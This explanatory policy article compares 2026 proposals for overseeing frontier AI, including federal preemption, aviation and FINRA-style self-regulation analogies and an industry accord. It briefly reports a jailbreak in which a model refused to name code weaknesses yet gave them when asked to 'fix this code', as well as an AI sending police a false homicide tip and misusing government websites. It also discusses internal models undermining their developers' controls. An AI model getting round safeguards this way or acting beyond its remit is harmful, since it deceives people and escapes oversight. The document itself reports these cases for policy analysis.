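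The lack of finished federal tests matters most for preemption. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", California, New York and Illinois try out similar laws, Congress adopts the common core, and federal law then displaces state rules on the same frontier risks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that the three states were moving the country toward a common baseline. Khan is more skeptical because the existing laws and voluntary schemes do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests. If preemption took effect in 2027 and the federal tests were ready in 2030, developers would spend three years with neither state rules on these risks nor federal tests.

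OpenAI does say that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but a law can be in place long before an agency can enforce it. Anthropic's conditions are much more protective, although they in effect make its own plan the minimum. Anthropic would have Congress displace state laws only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and then only for specific functions such as catastrophic-risk testing. Courts would resolve any doubt in favor of the states, and a company that complied with federal rules could still be sued under state law.

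### Models that stay inside the company

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that most of the risk comes from internal deployment. If he is right, blocking a model's release would come too late to prevent most of the risk. A company might use a model for months to write code, run experiments and help train the next model before selling it. During that time the model may have wide access to the company's computers and fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers.

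The strength of this objection depends on the danger. Criminals cannot use an unreleased model unless someone steals it, so the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons still rises most at release. But loss of control could happen before release, since a model could undermine its developer's controls without having any customers, and automated research takes place almost entirely inside the company.

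OpenAI's proposal emphasizes pre-release testing but also covers models used inside companies. Certified assessors would periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments", how the company monitors them, and how much they speed up AI research, then report to CAISI. But CAISI could only pass the information on to policymakers, and the duty to report incidents would apply mainly to deployed models.

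Anthropic's proposals partly cover internal deployment, although Mowshowitz wrote that they "entirely ignore" it. The risk reports they call for would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than those the company sells, and the evaluator would have access to the most capable ones. But a company could start using a new model internally the day after a report and publish nothing about it for almost six months. It is also unclear whether the agency's power over "deployment" would extend to a model that only employees use. Neither plan would require an outside check before internal use begins or let the government halt training. Amodei accepts that future systems may resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need tougher measures, and he later wrote about slowing development.

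### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on its design and applies for approval. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the specific rules that the aircraft must meet, and adds special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover. Next, the manufacturer writes a plan for each rule, explaining which test, analysis or inspection will show that the design complies. The FAA evaluates these plans and sets acceptance criteria. It also audits the factory. Inspections and test flights then produce the main evidence, which is judged against the criteria already set. If the aircraft passes, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design and, finally, a production certificate that allows the company to manufacture it.

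Certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified one takes three to five, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. A frontier model would be obsolete well before then, so an AI agency could copy the order of the steps but would have to complete them faster.

The FAA leaves most of the checking to manufacturers. Federal law lets it delegate work to units inside these companies, whose members are employees acting on the agency's behalf. The law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization* that such a unit can review design data, find that it complies with the rules and draft the certification documents. The FAA then assesses this work and issues the type certificate only if it agrees. In *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, the aviation news site AVweb cited a government audit that found manufacturers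 did more than 90 percent of the work. The FAA is formally right to insist that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, but it often bases its decision on evidence from the applicant's own staff.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a 2017 update of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on a reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

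The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month inquiry, blamed faulty engineering assumptions (including about how pilots would respond), secrecy at Boeing and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. It called this regulatory capture. The magazine *Plane & Pilot* highlighted the conflict of interest facing Boeing employees who did the FAA's work while Boeing was under pressure to produce aircraft quickly. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

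The FAA therefore had every power that Anthropic wants for an AI agency, and more, since no one could fly passengers on the aircraft without its approval, but it still approved the design. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were broken. A veto does little good if the regulator depends on the company for information and its managers will not listen to its engineers.

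The FAA treated the Boeing 737 MAX as a minor change to an existing design, so the plane got an amended certificate instead of a new one. AI companies update their models constantly, so both plans need a rule for which updates require a new examination. OpenAI leaves that threshold to be set later. Anthropic would require a new system card when a model is "materially more capable" than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A developer could still describe a dangerous update as immaterial, deliberately or by mistake.

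Anthropic's 15-day limit for incident reports might be too long for a fault that can recur the next day, especially in a model that thousands of companies are using at once. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to switch off the power to the affected controls. The captain logged the warnings but not the remedy, so the next crew did not know it.

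The case doesn't discredit aviation regulation as a whole. The crashes were shocking partly because flying had become so safe over the previous two decades.

### Does an AI model have a failure standard?

Aircraft regulators can define failure in advance. The structure of a large airliner must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A system failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in about a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the measured reliability of individual parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, relied on one sensor at a time, so it lacked the protection of a second.

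AI developers have nothing comparable. The agency Anthropic proposes could act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic harm in line with California's law, which refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But neither the law nor Anthropic's framework gives a probability, so two evaluators could agree that a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to such a disaster in a year and still disagree about whether that is significant. Several companies' safety frameworks measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so their standards could weaken together.

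This problem was central to the Fable dispute. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Fable refused to answer when asked about the weaknesses in a piece of code, but gave the same information when asked to "fix this code". Mowshowitz quotes a report in *WIRED* that officials wanted Anthropic to make the guardrails impossible to circumvent before the model returned, which security experts said could not be done. Later that month, officials and Anthropic were discussing a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, according to a Politico story summarised in Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026). In aviation, regulators and companies would have had that discussion before a dispute like this one.

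Even with an agreed standard, it would be hard to verify that a model meets it. If testers make 30,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards and all of them fail, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts of the same kind would succeed. But if users make a million such attempts a day, up to 100 a day might still succeed. Attackers also invent new kinds of attempt, while the physical forces on an aircraft wing don't adapt to its weak points. And developers can't simply multiply the failure rates of several safeguards, as engineers do with sensors, because a single prompt may defeat them all.

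So the aviation analogy supports independent checks, written criteria and a power to block models, but not yet a pass mark for safety. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to base three of its four grounds for blocking a model on procedure. An agency can more easily establish whether an evaluator had enough access to a model than whether the model is safe. The risk is that companies would learn to complete the procedure, as Boeing did, and still release a dangerous model.

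### The four test systems under both plans

Both companies had the case of the cyber model in mind. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test the model before release and could warn that it gives substantial help to attackers. The developer would have to publish the warning but could start selling the model the same day. Under Anthropic's plan, the developer might release the model before any outsider had reviewed it. If the evaluator then found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek a fine, a ban on the developer's next model or, in an extreme case, limits on this one. Congress could make a stronger plan than either by combining OpenAI's pre-release testing with Anthropic's remedies.

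Under both plans, the government would learn about the in-house model, through OpenAI's periodic assessments or Anthropic's risk reports. Both companies treat automating AI research as a risk in its own right. But the evaluator OpenAI proposes could not stop the developer from using the model, and the agency Anthropic proposes could do so only if a court read "deployment" to include use by employees.

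Neither plan deals well with foreign open-weight models. Anthropic's thresholds do not depend on nationality, but a US agency would struggle to fine a company with no American business, and a fine based on revenue would have little effect on a company that gives its model away. Khan notes that OpenAI's incident reporting relies on developers observing how people use their models, which is impossible once people have downloaded them. OpenAI would ban federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, but private users, including criminals, could still use them. Against misuse by private users, the useful parts of both plans are the defensive ones. Anthropic, for example, wants the US cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each in under a week.

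Neither plan covers the hiring tool, but a new federal law could still affect a rejected applicant by weakening existing protections. Anthropic would expressly preserve state laws and private lawsuits outside the specific functions that Congress takes over. OpenAI would displace only state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", which should leave discrimination law intact. Khan, however, expects years of litigation over the boundary between frontier safety and ordinary consumer protection.

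## Could a body funded by the AI industry oversee it?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body that AI companies would mostly pay for and the US government would supervise. Its tests would be voluntary at first, but companies might later have to pass them to release a model in the United States. Industry-funded bodies have done useful work in American finance and nuclear power, but in both industries nearly every firm belongs to the body, and a government agency can use its own powers to intervene. The arrangements AI companies have agreed to since September are much weaker.

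### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he specified a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need scarce experts and a great deal of computing power.

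The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would be a "Frontier Lab", whatever the developer's size or nationality. All other models would be exempt. A start-up with no revenue would be covered if its model scored high enough, which avoids the main weakness of California's threshold.

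Hassabis wants the benchmarks to keep pace with AI's abilities, but raising the threshold would exempt some models that are about as useful to hackers as before. If a model had to score 80 to be tested this year and 90 next year, one that scored 85 would be tested now but exempt in a year. If the threshold stayed at 80, the body might soon have to test dozens of models, including those of the small firms that the exemption is supposed to spare.

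At first, labs would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release, so a lab could take part even if it shared its model only the day before. Testers would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards, and check that people can read the reasoning it writes before answering.

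The labs would help develop the first tests, which the body would update about quarterly. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train their models on the questions. It would also encourage labs to publish technical details of their models, protect the models from theft, vet important staff and pay for enough safety research.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. This licensing power would be stronger than the power Anthropic wants for its agency, which could block a model only after particular violations. Hassabis thinks this requirement "could quickly follow" but gives no date for it and no criterion for deciding that the tests are ready. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the pragmatic case for starting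 voluntarily but asked for a precise roadmap to compulsory review. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis does not explain who would decide on a slowdown or what would happen to a lab that refused. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law unless Congress exempts them.

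The plan was popular with people who rarely agree. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis models his proposal on FINRA, the self-regulator of US securities brokers. Since the 1930s, federal law has allowed private associations to regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The legal scholar Mark Thomas describes this arrangement in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as the SEC's.

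A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Both processes are much faster than an act of Congress. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

FINRA can fine or expel a firm, make it repay customers, and suspend brokers. A broker who disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board currently has twelve public governors and ten from the industry (Thomas, 2026).

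Hassabis's plan includes a board and a source of money, but no penalties, appeals or named supervisor. Thomas thinks enforcement is the least developed part of all the proposals for a FINRA for AI. Making membership compulsory and the rules binding would also take legislation. The courts don't let a private body make binding rules unless a government agency approves them, so the new body could not make its voluntary tests mandatory on its own.

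### FINRA's record

FINRA and its predecessor have had embarrassing failures. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, so investors overpaid. FINRA's predecessor was running the market at the time, and the SEC made it give more board seats to outsiders. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who had run a member firm for decades. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite several tip-offs, so the case is poor evidence that a government agency would have done better.

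Critics also say that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. For example, a firm that saved $20 million a year by neglecting compliance would come out ahead even if it paid a $10 million fine every other year. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect.

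SLCG Economic Consulting studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA did not use the label in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that make money by suing brokers, so its count may be too high, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled no firms.

The SEC has reviewed the arrangement several times, and Thomas reports that it has always found that the benefits in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risks of capture. But the SEC has an interest in keeping the arrangement, since it would have to find more than a billion dollars a year to do FINRA's work itself. FINRA is probably good at routine inspection of thousands of small firms and worse at confronting large ones, and a regulator of frontier AI would deal almost entirely with large firms.

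### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The US nuclear industry relies on a private body with even less formal power. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Thomas points out that both direct regulation and insurance had failed to prevent the accident. INPO has no government supervisor and cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its inspection teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies' plants, examine and grade each site. INPO doesn't make the grades public, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

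This worked partly because the companies expected to suffer for each other's mistakes. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Most of the companies also sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little reason to keep secrets from each other about how to run a reactor safely. Bad grades also cost companies money, because the industry's mutual insurer considered them when setting premiums.

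The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant down, backed up INPO's peer pressure. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the owner to fix it. After the shutdown, INPO's criticism of the owner's recovery plan helped force out the company's top executives. Peer pressure was much more effective once the government had acted.

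### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

AI companies share some of each other's risks. When the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at launch, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios. An AI disaster would probably bring strict rules for every lab, including the careful ones, so each company has a reason to want its rivals inspected.

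But AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas nuclear operators mostly did not. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting an unreleased Anthropic model could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. A body for AI would therefore need its own permanent inspectors. Thomas suggests budgeting about $1 million a year for each good AI engineer. He would let companies lend staff only to the committees that draft the rules.

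Inspectors also need to know what good practice is. Nuclear engineers could compare plants by counting unplanned shutdowns. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that "there is no settled science" for frontier AI. They want the body to certify a company's testing and monitoring processes rather than a particular model at a particular moment, because models change so often. They also want it to admit that its early results are provisional.

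Thomas expects the body to have perhaps a dozen members, so a fraudster could not hide among them as Madoff did among thousands of brokers. But a small membership would also make each company powerful. If five labs shared the costs equally, each would provide 20 percent of the budget and could do serious damage by leaving. An average FINRA member provides about 0.03 percent and has to remain a member to stay in business.

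Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. This is a little unfair to FINRA, because brokers have to pay it regardless of what it finds, whereas bond issuers could switch to a more generous agency. The comparison fits a voluntary AI body much better.

Two proposals would make industry funding less of a problem. Nguyen and colleagues would fund the writing of standards entirely from outside the industry and have AI companies fund shared testing equipment. Contracts lasting several years would commit the companies to providing both money and access, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas prefers a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, including companies that run foreign and open-weight models on American computers.

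Secrecy is a problem FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results to publish, which to share only with the lab and which to classify. Otherwise officials may classify more and more results, and the public would have to trust the body without seeing its work.

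### What the companies and the White House have set up

Within days of Hassabis's essay, the White House was considering a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan would have put the SEC in charge of the new body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the tests would be or who would pay for them. The plan then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

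The companies went ahead without the government. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) noted that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the body would have no government oversight.

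On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate accord at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that the promises will later become law.

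The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the government's Super Intelligence Force. The force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

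The table compares the accord with the companies' own body, using details from *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

| | White House accord | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Duties | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | Standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents; certifying auditors |
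| Staff | Each company's own staff and the auditor it hires | No chief executive chosen as of September |
| Funding | Each company pays for its own checks | Presumably the member companies |
| Enforcement | No penalties | Not set out as of September |
| Start | First deadline 31 December 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

The authority has therefore probably not tested anything yet. If it starts to certify auditors, it could make the accord more useful, because each company now picks its own. Under the accord's main commitments, no company inspects another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Each would police itself with the help of a firm it pays, which is closer to the credit-rating arrangement than to FINRA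 or INPO.

The government has kept some control. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had improperly interacted with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Companies may well obey, given what happened to Anthropic's models in June. But a company would struggle to know in advance what the government requires, or how to appeal.

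### Is self-regulation enough?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, thinks industry self-regulation is not enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, he emphasised that AI labs' decisions need to serve the public interest. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written after the White House meeting, objected that the companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines support this objection because each company will write its own minimum standards, so a company could make its audit easier to pass by setting a low standard.

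Wheeler has long wanted enforceable standards that are the same for everyone. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), he and Blair Levin warned that without such standards some companies will cut corners, as in the two-company race, and leave society to bear the damage. Wheeler would probably create a new agency. In the podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), he argued that existing agencies lack the culture, structure and staff to regulate as flexibly as AI requires.

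Other critics disagree about how much self-regulation to keep. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called the technology industry's past attempts at it "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would allow self-regulatory bodies a narrow role under public oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

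Defenders of an industry-funded body mainly reply that it can hire better people and adapt faster than an agency. Ten engineers paid $1 million a year each would use up the $10 million budget that ABC News reported for the government's testing center. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay high salaries, charge the industry fees and use quick procedures, but doubts that it ever would. Congress has done some of this before, for example with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which is funded by fees from banks and pays more than the ordinary civil service, though nowhere near $1 million.

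The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a stronger argument, that a private body could update its tests almost as fast as AI develops. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports such a body for much the same reason, though a year earlier the newspaper had published an article that called such bodies opaque and unaccountable and proposed abolishing them.

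However, these replies defend a body like FINRA, not the arrangements that AI companies have now. Thomas wants compulsory membership and a government supervisor that can write a rule if the industry will not. Even the Cato Institute would let a federal agency make the final decision in cases that could keep a model off the market. The replies therefore leave Wheeler's criticism of the accord largely unanswered. His disagreement with supporters of a supervised body is fairly small. Both would have experts write detailed tests and the government enforce them, and they differ mainly on whether the experts should work for an agency.

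Some of the companies now also want the law to do more. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing frontier AI development.

### The four test systems under Hassabis's plan

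The cyber model would almost certainly count as frontier-class. In the voluntary stage, its developer could share it with the body for up to 30 days, learn that it gives substantial help to attackers and release it anyway. Hassabis doesn't say whether the body would publish a bad result, so the public might learn less than under OpenAI's plan. In the mandatory stage, the developer could not release the model in the United States until it passed. The body would need a pass mark, which nobody has yet devised, and a developer whose model failed would need somewhere to appeal.

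The in-house model would largely escape oversight, because both stages of review depend on a release or a deployment in the US market. The body could encourage the developer to guard the model against theft, and a coordinated slowdown might cover it, but no rule would require the company to disclose the model's existence. Thomas's proposal would require models for internal use to pass the safety tests too.

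The plan would cover the foreign open-weight model, since Hassabis would apply it to frontier models from any country, "open or closed". The developer might never submit the model, but the body could download and test it after release. In the mandatory stage, a failed test could keep American businesses from using it. Thomas suggests a public registry of approved open-weight models, with penalties for companies that deploy any others. This would work better on businesses than on individuals, and hardly at all on criminals. Hassabis told Axios that, within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

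The hiring tool would be exempt because it runs on a modest model. The body would not test even a frontier model for discrimination unless its board added this. Nguyen and colleagues think the public would not trust an institution that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. They would reserve seats for public-interest organisations and protect funding for tests of effects on people's rights.

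## What did OpenAI's industrial policy paper and the economists' open letter ask for?

The oversight bodies described so far would do little for workers who lose their jobs to AI systems that work as intended. Three documents from 2026 address this problem. In April, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper whose proposals range from a national investment fund to audits of frontier models. In June, Anthropic proposed tying government support for workers to the unemployment rate. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers released "We Must Act Now", an open letter that called for new institutions but did not specify any.

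### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* contains eleven economic ideas and nine on safety and accountability. Many of these, such as building power lines faster or trying a four-day week at full pay, would not create an institution. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and they are closer to a list of topics than to draft legislation.

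The table covers the main proposals to create or strengthen an institution. It relies largely on The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

| | Who would run it | Who would pay | Would it bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | No manager named | Left to policymakers and AI companies | Only if contributions became compulsory |
| Fast-response safety nets | Existing benefit agencies | Taxpayers, perhaps through higher taxes on capital gains, AI profits and automated labour | Only through taxes |
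| Audits of frontier models | A new network of auditors, with a stronger CAISI | Unclear | Yes, once audits became compulsory |
| Incident reporting | A designated authority | Unclear | Unclear; the aim is learning, not punishment |
| International network | National AI institutes | Presumably their governments | Not directly |

OpenAI's paper proposed safety nets that would expand automatically. When signs of disruption crossed a set threshold, displaced workers would get more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers. The extra help would end once conditions stabilised. Congress would not have to pass an emergency law during each crisis, but it would first have to choose the thresholds, which OpenAI did not specify.

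The audits would apply only to a few companies and their most advanced models, before and after deployment. OpenAI proposed preparing for them rather than starting them immediately, though its June governance paper went further. The incident reports would include near misses, such as a model that showed worrying reasoning but caused no harm. The government could therefore be warned about an in-house model before any release.

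OpenAI also wants frontier companies to adopt structures that serve the public interest, such as the public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose. OpenAI is already a public benefit corporation, so it would have to change little.

### Who would pay for the public wealth fund?

The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal does not say where the fund's money would come from, so Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, suggests a source from an earlier proposal by Sam Altman. Each year, companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value.

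Al Arabiya's *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake* (2026) valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that valuation, Altman's levy would bring in about $21 billion of OpenAI shares in the first year, or roughly $60 for each American. If the fund sold nothing, it would own just over a fifth of the company after ten years. Other large companies would contribute too, so the eventual payments could be much bigger. But the fund would be little help to someone who lost a job in its first few years.

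In July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had discussed a more concrete version with President Trump and other officials, in which each leading American AI developer would put 5 percent of its equity into an investment vehicle. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $43 billion. The talks were at a very early stage. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would be more likely to bail it out.

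### Did OpenAI mean it?

Many critics thought the ideas reasonable but doubted the company's sincerity. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compared the paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after OpenAI lobbied him to. The bill would have required outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Salvaggio acknowledged that OpenAI may have objected to a state law, or to the details, rather than to the goals. He also noted that OpenAI could give the public a say in how its models behave without waiting for governments to require it.

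In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026) objected that contributions to the wealth fund looked voluntary. OpenAI had compared its agenda to the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, but Nemitz replied that those reforms put binding duties on companies that had fought them.

Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected reactions from policy specialists. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the ideas at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024, and thought the real gap was in how to carry them out. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, liked the suggestions on audits and incident reports, but noted that Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Anton Leicht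 of the Carnegie Endowment, who was harsher, thought such large social changes were unlikely to happen by themselves, so proposing them without political backing gave "cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to spend its lobbying money on the agenda instead.

By contrast, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* argued that research subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships tend to favour a handful of dominant firms.

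To Vima quoted Altman as saying in defence that some of the ideas would be good and some bad, but that the discussion was urgent. Gardels added that elected politicians had produced nothing as comprehensive. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 outside projects to work on the details, worth $1 million in total plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The Tax Foundation will study how to tax an economy with more AI, and another project will link signs of disruption to specific policy responses. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology had criticised OpenAI's June plan for relying on measurements that did not exist. The institute will now use its grant to develop indicators of uncontrolled self-improvement.

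The grants are a decent response to Feliz's point, although they average only about $71,000 and the results are due in 2027. They don't address Leicht's or Calvin's points. OpenAI would best show its sincerity by supporting a bill that imposed burdens on it.

### "We Must Act Now"

The economists' four-sentence letter, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), says AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer it towards complementing people.

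Four economists organised the letter: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Korinek was on leave from his university to lead Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

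Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers' announcement, counted sixteen Nobel laureates among the open letter's first signatories. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among those laureates. Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson, who are on the political right, also signed. Within two days the list had nearly 2,000 names.

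People from the AI industry also signed the letter. *Top economists, AI leaders warn of rapid economic upheaval* named OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. All of them signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers. The announcement disclosed Korinek's position at Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments respond to AI. But the letter is so general that it is hard to see what Anthropic would gain from the wording.

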